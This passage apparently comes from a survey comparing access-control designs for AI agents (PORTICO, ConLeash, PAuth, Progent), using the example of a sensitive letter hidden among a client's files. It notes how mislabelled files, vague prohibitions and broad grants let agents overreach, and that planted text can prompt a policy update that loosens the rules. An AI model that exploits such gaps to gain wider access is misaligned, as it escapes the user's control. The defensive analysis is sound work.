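Bookkeeping would be harder to divide into stages than coding. Passing tests clearly show that a change to a program is finished, but no similar sign shows when the assistant has read enough invoices, so the user or the accounting software would have to mark the end of each stage. Santos-Grueiro argues that when a grant closes too soon, it at least leaves visibly unfinished work. That is true, and it makes an overly narrow contract fairly easy to correct, whereas an overly broad one leaves no unfinished work to notice.

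ConLeash has a similar problem with labels. Software can guess from its name that a `.env` file is sensitive, but it can't tell that from the name of a letter saved as `scan_0520.pdf`. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong classification can make ConLeash skip a question it should have asked, and that their guarantee applies to the software's description of a call, not to the call's full meaning. They reduce the risk by keeping the stricter label when the language model and the record of earlier data movements disagree. This would help if the letter had come from a folder already marked sensitive, but not if it were a colleague's new scan with no such history.

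A stronger protection is a prohibition that no approval can override. Participants wrote 48 of these, and ConLeash enforced 45 correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret. The user with the client folder could restrict outgoing email to addresses at the client's company. The assistant could still read the letter and email it to the client, but not to anyone outside that company. A ban on reading anything about staff would be closer to what the user wants but much harder for the software to apply.

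Sharma and colleagues regard vague instructions as a separate problem from excessive permissions. They point out that under OAuth, even a clear task like "transfer exactly $100 to Bob" requires a general permission to make transfers. They suggest that an agent read its interpretation back to the user before starting, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. This works well for payments, where the amount and recipient fit in one line, but less well for "the new papers", because the user may not know what is in `scan_0520.pdf` either. PAuth also assumes that the user carefully reviews each task. That is optimistic given how people treat frequent prompts, although one review per task is easier to keep up than one per action.

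*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment of Progent, objects that its guarantees depend heavily on whether the rules are correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Shi and colleagues now have a language model write most of the rules, which saves labor but doesn't guarantee that they match what the user meant. The assessment also warns that planted text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The logical comparison addresses this objection as long as the approver refuses bad expansions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a vague task or a careless approval can give the agent too much access. In attacks aimed at the updating process, with every expansion approved automatically, slightly more attacks succeeded than before.

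When no rule covers a call, several of the designs refuse it or ask the user by default, so a forgotten rule usually only takes up the user's time. This default doesn't protect the letter, because a rule for the folder covers it and the software applies that rule correctly. The date the letter appeared could distinguish it from the older files, but PORTICO, ConLeash, PAuth and Progent don't compare that date with the date of the grant. Such a comparison couldn't distinguish the letter from an invoice that arrived the same day, but it would let the harness identify the 25 files the user had not seen when giving permission.
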